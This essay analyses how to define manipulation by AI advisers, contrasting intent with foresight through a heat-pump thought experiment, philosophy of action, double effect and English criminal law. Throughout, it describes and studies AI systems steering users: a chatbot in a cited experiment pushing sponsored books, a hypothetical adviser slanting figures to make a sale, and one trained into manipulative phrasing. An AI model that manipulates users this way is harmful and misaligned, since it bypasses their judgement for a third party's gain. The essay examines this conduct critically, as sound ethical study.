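# Intent and Foresight in Defining Manipulation by AI

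## What does it mean to ask whether an AI meant to change someone's mind?

Philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists all study manipulation by artificial intelligence. The subject concerns how AI systems, especially chatbots built on large language models (programs that learn from huge amounts of text how to produce more of it), change what people believe, want or do. Philosophers and lawyers often judge one person's influence on another partly by what the influencer intended. It is unsettled whether this approach suits machines, and what it would mean for a machine to intend an effect on someone or merely to foresee it. Researchers, regulators and AI companies use definitions that differ on these questions.

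A householder whose gas boiler is near the end of its life might ask an AI adviser to compare a new boiler with a heat pump, an electric device that draws heat into the house from the air or ground outside. She leans towards gas at first, but by the time the adviser has gone through prices, running costs, noise and insulation, she leans towards the heat pump. There are four different possible explanations for that change.

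1. The candid adviser aims at an accurate comparison. It also predicts, correctly, that an accurate comparison will turn her away from gas.
2. The selling adviser slants the comparison, because a householder who has changed her mind will buy a heat pump from the company that runs it.
3. The interested adviser aims at an accurate comparison, but it also gains if she changes her mind.
4. The blind adviser predicts nothing about her. In training, its developer's procedure favoured whichever phrasings changed people's minds, and those phrasings now come out when somebody asks about heating.

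Words like "aims" and "predicts" describe what explains the adviser's output, and using them doesn't require supposing that the adviser is conscious. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) includes the same caveat about a system's intent.

None of the four cases is far-fetched. An experiment has already tested something like the selling adviser. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, had 2,012 people choose an e-book from a real catalogue after secretly marking a random fifth of the titles as sponsored. When a search engine ranked the sponsored titles higher, 22.4% of people picked one, about what chance alone would give. When a chatbot was instructed to steer people towards them, 61.2% picked one, and fewer than a quarter of those people reported noticing any bias. When a chatbot only listed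 the sponsored titles first, in neutral words, 26.8% picked one, so most of the effect seems to have come from what the model wrote. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) describes a case much like the heat-pump one, in which an answer to a car-buying question stresses the advantages of electric vehicles because the electric vehicle industry paid for the emphasis. The answer promotes no named product, so there is no particular sentence to label "Sponsored".

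The candid adviser's foresight is realistic too. *A Hybrid Theory and Data-driven Approach to Persuasion Detection* (2025) used language models to rate arguments from Change My View, a Reddit forum where people post opinions and invite others to change their minds. The ratings helped a statistical model predict which arguments had worked. Predicting how one particular householder will react is a different and probably harder task. As for the blind adviser, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) describes a hypothetical algorithm that tries out variations of a platform's content and interface and keeps those that increase a target such as purchases. It could easily settle on a variation that we would call manipulative if a person had chosen it.

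### Three questions in one

People who ask whether the adviser "meant" to change the householder's mind tend to be asking three questions at once: whether the system caused the change, whether it manipulated her, and who is answerable for the result.

Causation is the simplest of these ideas. The adviser caused the change if the householder would have kept her old view without its answer. Researchers test for causation by comparing groups of people. In one experiment summarised in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence on AI risks, people's beliefs about the answers to trivia questions moved by 17 percentage points after they talked to AI systems and by 9 points after they talked to other humans. "Influence" here means any change in a person's beliefs, preferences or behaviour that another's action causes, whether or not the change was intended or foreseen.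 All four advisers influenced the householder, but that alone is no reason to criticise them. Cardiff University's *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* (2024) borrows an example from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in which a passenger influences a driver by warning of an obstacle on the road, and the driver should be glad of the warning.

So the dispute is about what more is needed, beyond the adviser causing a change, for that change to be something it did *to* her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a packed subway car where passengers cannot help bumping into one another. Jones, on his way to a job interview, uses the crush to knock a rival candidate out of the door just as it closes. He is not excused because some bumping was inevitable. Similarly, any comparison of heating systems has to put something first and leave something out, so it will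 inevitably push in some direction, but that does not excuse an adviser that chooses the direction to make a sale. The case shows that a bad aim can make an ordinary bump wrong, but a bump can also be wrong without any aim behind it. A passenger who swings a heavy rucksack around without looking is at fault too, and the blind adviser may be more like him.

Manipulation is influence that is objectionable because of how it works on the person. How much the person's view changes is a poor guide to whether the influence was manipulative. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) ran nine studies for Google DeepMind with 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India. They found that how often a model used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict how successfully it influenced people. They also distinguish harm in the process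 from harm in the outcome. If a householder sees through a salesperson's slanted pitch and buys the boiler anyway, the salesperson has still tried to bypass her judgement, even though her view never changed.

Prevailing law does not recognise AI systems as legal persons, as *Intentionality is a Design Decision* (2026) notes, so liability has to fall on people and firms. Their intentions may not match anything true of the system. In the e-book experiment, the researchers wrote the instruction to steer people, so they clearly meant the steering, whether or not the chatbot did. The blind adviser's developer may never have wanted to push heat pumps on anybody, but *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) argues that this is no defence. On its account, people are responsible if their deliberate decisions made that category of output a foreseeable risk and they chose to run that risk,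 even if nobody intended the specific output. Intent still affects how much blame attaches, since courts, as *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) points out, treat premeditated acts differently from unintended mistakes. But a finding that the system itself had no intent would not excuse its makers, and Carroll and colleagues are emphatic that a finding of intent would not either.

### Persuasion, deception, coercion

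Comparing manipulation with three similar kinds of influence helps to define it. Rational persuasion, which the candid adviser uses, works by giving someone facts and reasons. According to Akbulut and colleagues, it succeeds only if the evidence survives the person's own scrutiny. The line between rational persuasion and manipulation is blurred. Graphic pictures of what smoking does to the body may tell a smoker nothing new, but Carroll and colleagues observe that they do not seem clearly manipulative.

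Deception is an attempt to make someone believe something the speaker thinks is false. Both papers treat it as a special case of manipulation, because people can also manipulate using only true statements. For example, someone who wants to keep you off a plane can tell you about real recent crashes. The selling adviser could do the same with a list of real gas explosions, which would pass a fact-check.

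Coercion leaves the person's reasoning alone and shrinks her options until only one is acceptable. An adviser would be coercing her if it controlled her old boiler and would switch it off in January unless she ordered a heat pump. She might be reasoning well when she gave in.

Akbulut and colleagues define manipulation as influencing someone's decisions by "deliberately circumventing or depreciating their capacity to reason". Applying this definition to a language model requires explaining what it means for a model to do something deliberately. If the word "deliberately" were dropped, the definition might well cover the blind adviser.

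### Five candidate standards

There are at least five competing standards for deciding whether an AI meant to change someone's mind, and each requires a different relation between the system and the change in the person's view.

- Goal: it acted in order to change her view, and the change was what it was ultimately after.
- Means to a goal: it acted in order to change her view because the change led to something else, such as a sale.
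- Near-certain foresight: it was as good as sure that its answer would change her view, whatever it was aiming at.
- Indifference or recklessness: it pursued a change in her view without caring whether its method gave her good reasons.
- Effect alone: its answer changed her view.

Most definitions combine one of these standards with a condition about technique, such as bypassing her reasoning, but even alone the standards sort the four advisers very differently. None of the four pursues the changed view for its own sake. Only a campaigning adviser, built to persuade people to give up gas, would meet the pure goal standard, so a useful standard of intent must also cover means. The selling adviser meets the means standard, and the candid one does not. Whether the interested adviser meets it depends on whether the gain played any part in producing the wording. Its answer may not reveal this,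 since the candid adviser could give the same answer word for word.

A test of near-certain foresight gives an uncomfortable result. The candid adviser counts as manipulative even though it did exactly what the householder asked, while the blind adviser does not, even though its phrasing survived training because of its power over people. If effect alone is the test, every adviser counts as manipulative, along with every honest leaflet. A test of indifference is harder to apply than it looks. The selling adviser plainly meets it if it will use any slant that closes the sale. Whether the blind adviser meets it depends on whether a system that represents nobody's reasons can disregard them.

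Published definitions fall across this range. The philosopher Marcia Baron, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, requires both the aim of getting the other person to do what one wants and recklessness about how one does it. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) uses the test of whether an assistant's hidden subversion of a user's deliberation "could reasonably be expected" to favour the AI, its designers or a third party. This is looser than near-certain foresight because it can apply even if nobody foresaw anything. Kenton and colleagues state in *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) that a language agent can manipulate without intending to, although they add other conditions, including that the person's response benefits the agent. At the far end, some work on recommender systems equates manipulation with any significant change in preference. Carroll and colleagues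 reasonably reject this, since people's preferences also shift without manipulation, and many of those shifts are improvements.

### Four features, and the trouble with intent

Carroll and colleagues bring some order to all this by sorting definitions according to four features: incentives, intent, covertness and harm.

A system has an incentive to influence a person when doing so would raise the reward it receives in training. The blind adviser had such an incentive. An incentive is not enough for manipulation, because the system may lack the data, training or capacity to act on it. Manipulation does not strictly require an incentive either, since a system with random initial settings has a tiny chance of producing a thoroughly manipulative reply.

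Covertness is the degree to which the person is unaware of how the system is trying to change her. Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably requires it, because if she knows and assents, the system is persuading her, and if she knows and does not assent, it is coercing her. That seems too simple, since nagging and guilt trips are common examples of manipulation, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that they are hard to miss. An adviser that brought up her grandchildren every time she mentioned gas would be openly manipulating her.

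To say that the adviser harmed the householder, we have to compare her with some baseline. If we compare her with how she was before the conversation, everything she learned counts as damage. If we compare her with how she would have been without the adviser, someone has to decide what she would have had instead (a brochure, another chatbot, no advice at all), and that choice is partly a judgement about which changes in people are good.

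Intent is the most contested of the four, because definitions disagree on whether to include it and both choices cause problems. For Carroll and colleagues, a system intends a behaviour if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. If a definition includes intent, somebody has to measure it. There is no agreement on what counts as planning, and most of the proposed formal tests require the system's model of the world and its objective, which nobody can read directly from a language model. Without intent, though, the definition covers too much. Systems often try moves more or less at random during training, and one of these might happen to be covert, harmful and well rewarded even if the system never repeats it. Carroll and colleagues regard this as closer to an accident, though the person affected may not see much difference. *Strengthening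 the EU AI Act* (2023) makes the same distinction between incidental and systematic behaviour in the legal debate.

Intent alone is not enough to define manipulation, either. As a precaution, some researchers have proposed counting all intentional influence as manipulation, whether or not it does harm. Under that definition, a program that orders maths exercises so that pupils learn more would be manipulating them, even though teaching is meant to change what pupils believe. People can also ask to be influenced. A householder who suspects that she sticks with gas out of habit might tell the adviser to persuade her to switch.

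The choice also determines how much of the problem the word "manipulation" covers. *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) asks how we should evaluate influence when no identifiable human intention accounts for it, as in the blind adviser's case. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) suggests that this unplanned manipulation may be a much greater threat than people who use AI to manipulate on purpose. If so, a definition that requires someone to have intended the manipulation would leave out most of what people worry about.

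## How does intending an effect differ from foreseeing it?

A definition of manipulation that requires an intention needs a way to separate the effects an adviser aims at from those it merely expects. Philosophers and judges worked on this problem for humans, mostly in cases about killing, long before anyone raised it about machines. An intended effect is part of the agent's reason for acting, as the goal or a step towards it. A foreseen side effect is one that the agent expects but does not act in order to produce. The candid adviser and the selling adviser may predict with equal confidence that the householder will turn away from gas, so their predictions can't distinguish them.

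### Asking why

The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe looked for the difference in the reasons people give. Her *Intention* (1957) defined intentional actions as those to which the question "Why?" applies in a particular sense, in which "the answer, if positive, gives a reason for acting" (quoted in O'Brien, *Actions and questions*). A man who says he knocked a cup off the table because something startled him gives a cause, not a reason for acting. A man who answers "I did not know I was doing that" rejects the question. Any action fits many descriptions, and the agent may be aware of only some of them, so the same action can be intentional under one description and unintentional under another.

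Anscombe's best-known example is a man who pumps poisoned water into a house. If he means to poison the people inside, he moves his arm to work the pump, works the pump to fill the tank, and fills the tank to poison them. Each purpose is the intention with which he does the thing before it. But suppose he only works there and knows about the poison. When someone asks why he is poisoning the household, he says that he didn't care about that and was just doing his job. Anscombe holds that he may still be very wicked, but that he isn't poisoning them intentionally, because his answer gives no reason for poisoning anybody.

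The two advisers differ in the same way. The selling adviser opened with the price of gas to make gas look expensive, so that she would give up on it and buy a heat pump from the company. Changing her mind was part of its plan. The candid adviser opened with the price of gas because running costs were the biggest difference between the two systems, and it was trying to compare them accurately. It could have predicted at any point that she would turn away from gas, but that was not among its reasons for mentioning the price.

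Anscombe adds a check on whether an effect is intended, which is that nobody can do one thing to bring about another while accepting that the second won't happen if he does the first. The selling adviser would lose its reason for slanting the figures if it learned that they would leave this householder unmoved. The candid adviser would still have reason to give her accurate figures, even after learning that they wouldn't move her.

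The same words can express a forecast or an intention. *A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31* discusses the sentence "I am going to fail this exam". A student who is predicting failure will back this up with evidence, such as the revision he hasn't done, but one who means to fail will say what attracts him about failing. Similarly, either adviser could say "She is going to turn away from gas". The candid one would support this with evidence about how people react to such figures, while the selling one could mention wanting the sale.

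All of this depends on getting a truthful answer. Anscombe herself asks whether a man can settle what his intentions are just by saying so, and it is easy to say "I was only comparing heating systems" even when it is false.

### Plans, problems and second tries

In *Two Faces of Intention*, the philosopher Michael Bratman (1984) starts from the role intentions play in a person's thinking, which gives an observer evidence beyond the person's testimony. He views people as planners whose intentions are typically parts of plans that coordinate what they do over time. An intention therefore shows itself in three ways that a mere expectation does not.

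One difference is that someone who intends an effect has to work out how to bring it about. Bratman imagines that he intends to run a marathon and expects the race to wear down his sneakers. To run, he also intends to reach the track by nine. He has to work out how to get there, but he spends no time working out how to wear down his sneakers, because he only foresees that effect.

An intention also rules out plans that conflict with it. Someone can rationally want to play basketball and finish a paper today while knowing there isn't time for both, but intending to do both would be irrational because the two plans can't both succeed. Merely expecting an effect doesn't rule out plans to prevent it. The runner who expects to wear down his sneakers could also put in new insoles to save them without his plans conflicting.

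The third mark of intending an effect is tracking, which means adjusting one's actions to bring the effect about. The runner adjusts his course to what he sees of the track, but he does not adjust it to wear out his sneakers. If they were still in good condition after the race, he would not run a few more miles to wear them out.

The selling adviser shows all the marks of intending to change her mind. It treats her attachment to gas as an obstacle and searches for an argument that will remove it. It can't combine that plan with a paragraph on how well a new boiler would suit her. If she replies that she still prefers gas, it tries another argument. The candid adviser doesn't treat her preference as an obstacle. It can praise the boiler where praise is deserved, and if she understands the figures and says she is staying with gas, it has nothing left to do.

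That condition complicates the third mark, because a good adviser also tracks the person's beliefs, checking whether she has understood and trying again when she gets something wrong. Bratman saw the same complication in his own example, where a runner might watch the wear on his sneakers because he uses them as a pedometer. He concluded that a lack of tracking suggests that there is no intention, but that tracking alone does not prove there is one. The two advisers differ in when they stop, since the candid one stops once she has the running costs right, while the selling one continues until she has given up on gas.

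Bratman also distinguished intending an effect from causing it intentionally, which matters later for the law. Suppose the runner's sneakers are a family heirloom, and he notices during the race that he is ruining them. Bratman thinks we would then say that he wore them down *intentionally*, even though he never *intended* to. We call an action intentional partly to mark what a person is responsible for. The nineteenth-century philosopher Henry Sidgwick went further and proposed that intended consequences include all those a person foresees as certain or probable, because people are still responsible for bad consequences they foresaw but did not desire. Bratman accepts the point about responsibility but keeps it out of his account of the mind. If we said that the runner intended to wear down his sneakers, we would be ascribing an intention that gives him no problem to solve, guides none of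 his actions, and does not help us predict what he does next.

Distinguishing intent from foresight seems sensible for AI as well. A developer may be accountable for an effect that its system foresaw, even if the system was not trying to bring it about.

### Two bombers

The traditional case that the difference matters morally is the doctrine of double effect, which people usually trace to Thomas Aquinas's discussion of self-defence. Aquinas argued that a man may save his own life by an act that also kills his attacker, if he intends only to save himself and uses no more force than he needs. The general doctrine, as stated in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*, is that it is sometimes permissible to cause a harm as a foreseen side effect of doing good, even where it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means to the same good.

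The standard illustration compares two bombers. In Bratman's version, which Information Philosopher's *Double Effect* reproduces from a later book, Terror Bomber attacks a school because killing the children will terrorise the enemy's population and weaken its war effort. Strategic Bomber attacks a munitions plant, knowing that his bombs will also kill the children in the school next door. He has worried about this a great deal and decided that destroying the plant is worth it. Both men are sure that the children will die, and the same number die in each case. But only Terror Bomber needs the deaths for his plan to work. Many people conclude that only Strategic Bomber could be acting permissibly.

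The fact that Strategic Bomber didn't intend the deaths is not enough to justify his act. Traditional versions of the doctrine also require that the act itself be acceptable, that the bad effect not be the means to the good one, and that there be a serious enough reason for allowing the harm. The Encyclopedia gives the example of a doctor who treats the pain of kidney stones with a lethal dose of morphine. He could hardly defend himself by saying that he was only treating the pain. Michael Walzer added that people who foresee a harm must try to reduce it, even at some risk or loss to themselves.

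The doctrine of double effect may not apply to the candid adviser, because turning away from gas for good reasons doesn't harm the householder. It matters more if the adviser predicts that a true sentence about carbon monoxide will leave her terrified of a safe boiler. The adviser isn't trying to frighten her and gains nothing from her fear. Under double effect, it may still include the sentence if the information is important enough, but it should first look for a wording that informs her without frightening her. An adviser that foresaw the fear and didn't try to rephrase would be at fault, even though it never intended to cause the fear.

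### The purchase or the belief?

The contrast between the bombers depends on Terror Bomber intending the deaths, which is surprisingly hard to show. He needs the enemy's population to lose heart. As the philosopher Jonathan Bennett pointed out, his plan would work just as well if the children only seemed dead until the war was over. So perhaps he intends only that they seem dead, and their deaths are a side effect of the only way he has to make them seem so.

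If we describe a plan finely enough, almost any harmful means can be recast as a side effect. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness. Delaney's *Two Cheers for "Closeness"* describes the general worry that an apparently intended bad effect may turn out, on a closer look, to be a neutral intended effect accompanied by a bad effect that was only foreseen.

The same excuse is weak when it is made for a seller. The selling adviser's owner might say that they aimed at the purchase, not the belief, and would have been just as happy if the customer had bought the heat pump by accident. But the adviser had no way of getting an accidental purchase. It planned to make the sale by changing her mind, and it chose and revised its wording to do so. The belief was a means to the sale, even if the adviser didn't value it for its own sake. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton,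 2021), which adapts legal ideas of intent to software, cites an English case involving a similar excuse. A man had bribed a mayor in order to expose corruption, and the court held that he had intended to corrupt a public official, whatever he hoped to achieve by it.

A more careful seller would admit that he meant to change the customer's belief, but describe his aim more narrowly: "I aimed at her believing that the heat pump would be cheaper to run. I didn't aim at her believing something false." This is much harder to answer, because the sale depends on her believing the claim, and a true belief would sell the heat pump just as well as a false one. He could also say that his plan required her to be convinced, but didn't require him to convince her by frightening her rather than by giving her evidence. So the change in belief is plainly intended, but the features that make it objectionable,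 the falsehood or the bypassed judgement, can still count as side effects.

One way to block this is to stop requiring that the agent intend the harm itself. Warren Quinn suggested, as the Encyclopedia reports, that the morally important distinction is between direct and indirect agency. In harmful direct agency, someone is harmed because the agent deliberately involves her in something that serves his purpose through her involvement. The harm need not be useful to him. Terror Bomber meets this description even if his plan would work with the children only seeming to be dead, since he deliberately uses them. The selling adviser also meets it, because it uses the customer's fears and beliefs to make the sale and leaves her worse informed, even if the sale didn't require that.

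Quinn's proposal handles the seller well, but it also covers some acts that people admire. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade to shield others, for example, deliberately uses his own body. Quinn allowed that direct agency can be permissible and said only that it needs a stronger justification. The proposal also still needs an account of harm, because without one every teacher would need a special justification.

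Another reply is to rely on the ordinary concept of intention, which draws fewer distinctions than the philosophers' redescriptions do. Few people would accept a bomber's claim that he only intended the children to *seem* dead. Delaney offers a partial defence of double effect along these lines. But people can differ over which distinctions the ordinary concept ignores, and according to the Encyclopedia, no clear solution to the closeness problem has emerged.

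For beliefs, the most practical test may be what the seller would have chosen, rather than how he describes his aim. If he would have used an honest wording that was just as likely to close the sale, the falsehood was incidental. If he had no preference between the two wordings, he was indifferent to whether the buyer ended up with a true belief, and that is a fault whether or not we also call it an intention.

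### Judging the act or the agent

Some philosophers think the debate gives intention the wrong role. T. M. Scanlon argues that an agent's intention does not make an otherwise permissible act impermissible, but shows what was wrong with the way he decided. Judith Jarvis Thomson made a similar objection using the example of a pilot who asks, before taking off, whether he may bomb a town that contains both a munitions factory and a children's hospital. It would be very strange to reply that it depends on what he would intend when he dropped the bombs. He is asking about the factory, the hospital and the war, and he can't learn about them by examining his own intentions.

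The objection is powerful when two agents do the same thing. If the candid adviser and an adviser with a stake in the sale give the same fair comparison, it seems odd to say that the householder received acceptable advice from one and was wronged by the other. On Scanlon's view, the advice was acceptable in both cases, and the adviser with a stake was, at most, deciding badly.

But agents with different intentions rarely act alike for long. If the bombs miss the school, Terror Bomber has a reason to come back, while Strategic Bomber has a reason to be relieved. If the householder replies that she would still like a boiler, the adviser pursuing the sale will press her. When the next customer has a house that suits gas, the candid adviser will tell him so. An intention affects what an agent does when its first attempt fails or circumstances change, which matters to anyone deciding whether to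 rely on an adviser. Scanlon and Thomson could accept this. They would say that the later acts are wrong because of what they involve, and that the intention was useful for predicting them. But people who have to evaluate a system before releasing it may mainly need the concept of intention for reliable prediction.

### What counts as intended in law

Lawyers have extended the word "intention" to cover some effects that are only foreseen. Jeremy Bentham distinguished "directly" intentional consequences from those that are only "obliquely" so, and lawyers still speak of oblique intention when someone is virtually certain of a side effect and goes ahead. Ashton gives the Law Commission's example of a man who puts a bomb on an aircraft to collect the insurance. He does not want to kill the passengers, but he knows that they will almost certainly die if the bomb goes off. Very few people would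 want a court to treat those deaths as unintended.

English judges took decades to decide how certain the person has to be. In 1961 a court could find that a defendant had foreseen whatever a reasonable person would have foreseen, but Parliament reversed that rule in 1967. In the 1970s a woman who burned down her rival's house, killing the children inside, was guilty of murder because she knew death or serious injury was highly probable. Later decisions raised the threshold, and the House of Lords confirmed the higher standard in *R v Woollin* (1998). Woollin had lost his temper and thrown his three-month-old son onto a hard surface, fracturing the baby's skull and killing him. The prosecution accepted that he did not want to kill or seriously injure the child. The trial judge told the jury they could find the necessary intention if Woollin had realised there was a "substantial risk" of serious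 injury, and they convicted him of murder.

The Lords replaced the conviction with one for manslaughter. They held that referring to substantial risk had blurred the distinction between intention and recklessness. Where a simple direction isn't enough, a jury may not find the necessary intention unless they are sure that death or serious injury was a virtual certainty, barring some unforeseen intervention, and that the defendant appreciated this.

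The judgment left some doubt about whether foresight of a virtually certain result is intention or only evidence of it. Lord Steyn wrote that "a result foreseen as virtually certain is an intended result", which makes the foresight a form of intention. But the direction to juries only states when they are not *entitled* to find intention, which could mean that foresight is evidence they remain free to reject. *Woollin: more on foresight and all that* discusses this dispute, and its author had read the earlier leading case as treating foresight mainly as evidence. Lord Steyn also warned that "intent" need not mean the same thing throughout criminal law, so nobody should copy the murder rule directly into a law about persuasion.

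The American Model Penal Code, a template that many states have adapted, avoids much of this difficulty by giving foresight its own name. It has four grades of fault. If the result in question is that the householder comes to believe something false about the cost of gas, they work roughly like this:

- Purpose: producing the false belief is the adviser's conscious object.
- Knowledge: the adviser has some other object, but is practically certain that its answer will leave her with the false belief.
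- Recklessness: it is aware of a substantial risk that she will be misled, has no good justification for taking that risk, and takes it anyway.
- Negligence: it is unaware of the risk, but should have been aware of it.

Of the four grades, only negligence could apply to the blind adviser, because the other three require an awareness that it lacks. Even negligence is hard to apply, because it is unclear whose carefulness to compare the adviser's with. Ashton wonders whether the law's "reasonable person" would have to become a reasonable algorithm.

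Virtual certainty is also a demanding standard for persuasion, because people's reactions are harder to predict than a bomb's effects. Even the chatbot that steered people towards sponsored e-books failed with more than a third of them, so nobody could have been virtually certain about any particular person. But a company running such a chatbot for a million customers can be virtually certain that the steering will change some of their choices without knowing whose, much as the man with the bomb need not know who is on the flight.

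Purpose has no such threshold, so an agent can intend an effect it thinks unlikely. In Ashton's example, an assassin fires from so far away that he will probably miss, but if he hits his target, he intended to. Likewise, if a selling adviser expects to persuade only one householder in fifty and succeeds with one, it intended to persuade that householder.

The legal scholar J. C. Smith argued for an exception to oblique intention, under which people would not count as intending a result that they are acting to prevent. His example was a father who throws his child from a burning house, knowing that the fall will cause serious injury, because the child will otherwise die. The exception is close to double effect, and it shows that lawyers too have been reluctant to let foresight alone settle what a person intends.

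### The chairman who didn't care

The way people ordinarily use the word "intentionally" seems to be a poor guide to such questions, judging by an experiment by the philosopher Joshua Knobe. In *Intentional Action and Side Effects in Ordinary Language* (2003), he gave people a short story about the chairman of a company. A vice-president tells the chairman that a new programme will increase profits and will also harm the environment. The chairman replies that he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and just wants to make as much profit as he can. They start the programme, and the environment is harmed. Other people read a version in which the programme would *help* the environment, the chairman cared just as little, and the environment benefited.

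In both stories, the chairman has the same goal, foresees the effect on the environment and is indifferent to it. Yet according to a later paper by Knobe, 82% of readers of the harm story said he had harmed the environment intentionally, while only 23% of readers of the help story said he had helped it intentionally. A second pair of stories with the same structure gave similar results. *The Knobe Effect*, a review of the early research, lists replications with different cases, cultures and age groups, and treats the effect as robust.

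What Knobe's results show is less clear. Under one family of explanations, the ordinary concept of intentional action includes a moral judgement. Under another, the concept is morally neutral and something else, such as the wish to blame the chairman, influences people's answers. Bratman's distinction suggests a version of the first. If we use "intentionally" partly to mark what people must answer for, it makes sense to use it more readily for harms. Bratman had left open whether someone must care about a foreseen effect to bring it about intentionally. Judging by Knobe's results, most people don't require that when the effect is bad.

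People's judgments about intention may depend on whether they already disapprove of the act, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use intention to decide whether something was wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a man who diverts a runaway trolley away from a rare wildflower and into a workman. People may be inclined to say that he intended the death, but not to say so about someone who diverts the trolley into one workman to save five. If they say the first man intended the death because they already disapprove of what he did, they can't use that intention to justify their disapproval.

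The same circle could appear in judgements about AI. If panellists are asked whether an adviser "intentionally" turned a householder against gas, those who dislike heat pumps may say yes more often than those who like them, even though they all read the same transcript. Knobe wrote that ordinary language is not "a court of final appeal" here, and that effects people call intentional might turn out not to be intentional. It seems safer to ask narrower questions that invite blame less directly, such as whether the adviser would have worded its answer differently if it had expected the wording to leave the householder's view unchanged.

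### Why beliefs are different

Nearly all of these examples involve death or injury, which makes the distinction look more useful for persuasion than it is. Everyone agrees that a child's death is terrible, whatever the bomber intended. Asking what he intended then helps to decide how much to blame him, or whether anything could justify what he did.

A changed belief is not a bad outcome in itself. People normally tell someone something in order to change what that person believes. The candid adviser intends the householder to learn what a heat pump costs to run, though it doesn't intend to turn her against gas. Its aim of informing her passes Anscombe's test, because it explains why the adviser included the figures. The aim also has Bratman's marks of intention, because the adviser will look for a clearer wording if she misreads them. The candid adviser intends her new belief about running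 costs as fully as the selling adviser intends anything it does to her, and that belief is what she asked for.

Foresight is no better at distinguishing manipulation from legitimate influence. Anyone who explains something clearly to an attentive listener can be nearly certain that the listener will believe it. A rule that treats nearly certain effects as intended works for someone who plants a bomb on an aircraft, but it would count good explanations among the clearest cases of manipulation.

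The selling adviser's fault must therefore involve something more specific than intending or expecting to change the customer's mind. It is probably the adviser's indifference to whether its wording gives her a good reason to buy. Without that indifference, the adviser would be like a salesperson who hopes a fair comparison will win the customer over, and few people would object to that.

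## Must a manipulator intend to manipulate?

If the selling adviser's fault is indifference to the householder's reasons, a definition of manipulation may not need to mention intention. Some philosophers hold that a manipulator must be trying to lead the other person astray. Others think he need only want something from her and take too little care over how he gets it, and a few require no intention at all. Many of them use the example of Iago, who convinces Shakespeare's Othello that his faithful wife is betraying him. Iago is a manipulator on all of these theories, so a piece of web software is a more useful example for choosing between them.

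### The page that won

The philosopher Michael Klenk uses automated A/B testing as a counterexample to theories of manipulation based on intention. An A/B test randomly shows each visitor to a website one of two versions of a page and records which version does better, for example at producing sales. Harry Brignull, who writes about deceptive web design, has described tools that run these tests and then install the winning version automatically. In Klenk's *Unravelling the Complexity of Manipulation Theories* (2024), a designer only wants a page that is "good" in some vague sense, but she ends up with an exploitative one because it won the test.

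Suppose the company behind the heat-pump adviser uses such a tool on its booking page. The winning version has a clock that counts down to the end of a special offer, and the clock restarts whenever somebody reloads the page. Visitors see it and hurry to book. The designer hasn't looked at the page since she switched the tool on.

It matters where the clock came from. If a copywriter added it to panic people into booking, someone intended the panic, and the tool only picked the copywriter's version over another. The case is a real test of the theories only if nobody had that aim, perhaps because a language model generated all the versions. Even then, as Klenk points out in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, someone who tests versions on visitors does aim to affect them, and only the way it happens is unintended.

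### Trying to lead someone astray

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulating someone as intentionally and covertly influencing her decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how she makes them. The influence is covert if she isn't aware of it and couldn't easily discover it by trying to work out what was affecting her. The weaknesses include biases most people share, such as judging a price against the first number they saw, and personal weaknesses a company can find in its data. The paper cites a 2017 newspaper report that Facebook could tell when teenagers felt insecure. Facebook said it had never used this information to target advertisements.

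Susser and colleagues think hiddenness is essential because a person who knows about an influence can allow for it when she decides. If she only finds out later, she feels "played". They answer the objection that people notice nagging and guilt trips by saying that in most such cases the manipulator tried to hide his strategy and failed, and that the attempt is what matters. This reply doesn't seem to cover every case. Klenk mentions an estate agent who fills a house with the smell of fresh cookies, which can work on buyers who know why the smell is there, and subscriptions so tedious to cancel that people give up, though the tedium is obvious.

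The countdown clock meets almost every condition in this definition. Visitors don't realise that the deadline is fake, the clock exploits their fear of missing out, and they would feel played if they found out. The designer intended to influence their decisions, as anyone who builds a shop does, but she wasn't targeting that fear or trying to hide anything. On a strict reading, then, nobody manipulated the visitors, although she would be manipulating them if she noticed the clock and kept it because it sold heat pumps.

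Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, pictured the manipulator as adjusting three "levers" inside another person: her beliefs, desires and emotions. Each lever has an ideal setting. Beliefs should be true, and the ones she attends to should be relevant to what she is deciding. Desires should match what she thinks she has most reason to do. Emotions should fit the facts and draw her attention to what is important. Someone acts manipulatively when he tries to move a lever away from its ideal setting, or further away from it, since few people's beliefs and desires are ideal to begin with.

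This covers many kinds of manipulation that involve no lies. In one of Noggle's examples, Jack and Jill are deciding whose family to visit for the holidays. Jack reminds Jill that she may soon lose her job, to make her anxious and therefore easier to bully. His reminder may be true, but it has nothing to do with the holidays.

Noggle's theory counts people as manipulators only if they intend to change someone's mind for the worse. It therefore also excludes good teachers and candid advisers, who are trying to make people's beliefs truer.

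Noggle's theory is about what the manipulator attempts, so the ideals that count have to be the manipulator's own. An adviser that sincerely passes on a wrong figure is mistaken but isn't manipulating anybody. A harder case would be a campaigner who sincerely thinks that everyone with a gas boiler ought to be terrified of it. If he terrifies a householder, he believes her fear is about right, so on Noggle's theory he hasn't manipulated her. There could be many cases like this because, as Noggle acknowledges, reasonable people often disagree about which emotion a situation calls for.

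The designer of the booking page wasn't trying to give anyone a false belief or a needless fear, so she isn't a manipulator on this theory either. Noggle later revised the theory and now holds that manipulators intend to make their victims commit a mistake, but the designer didn't intend anyone to make a mistake or panic.

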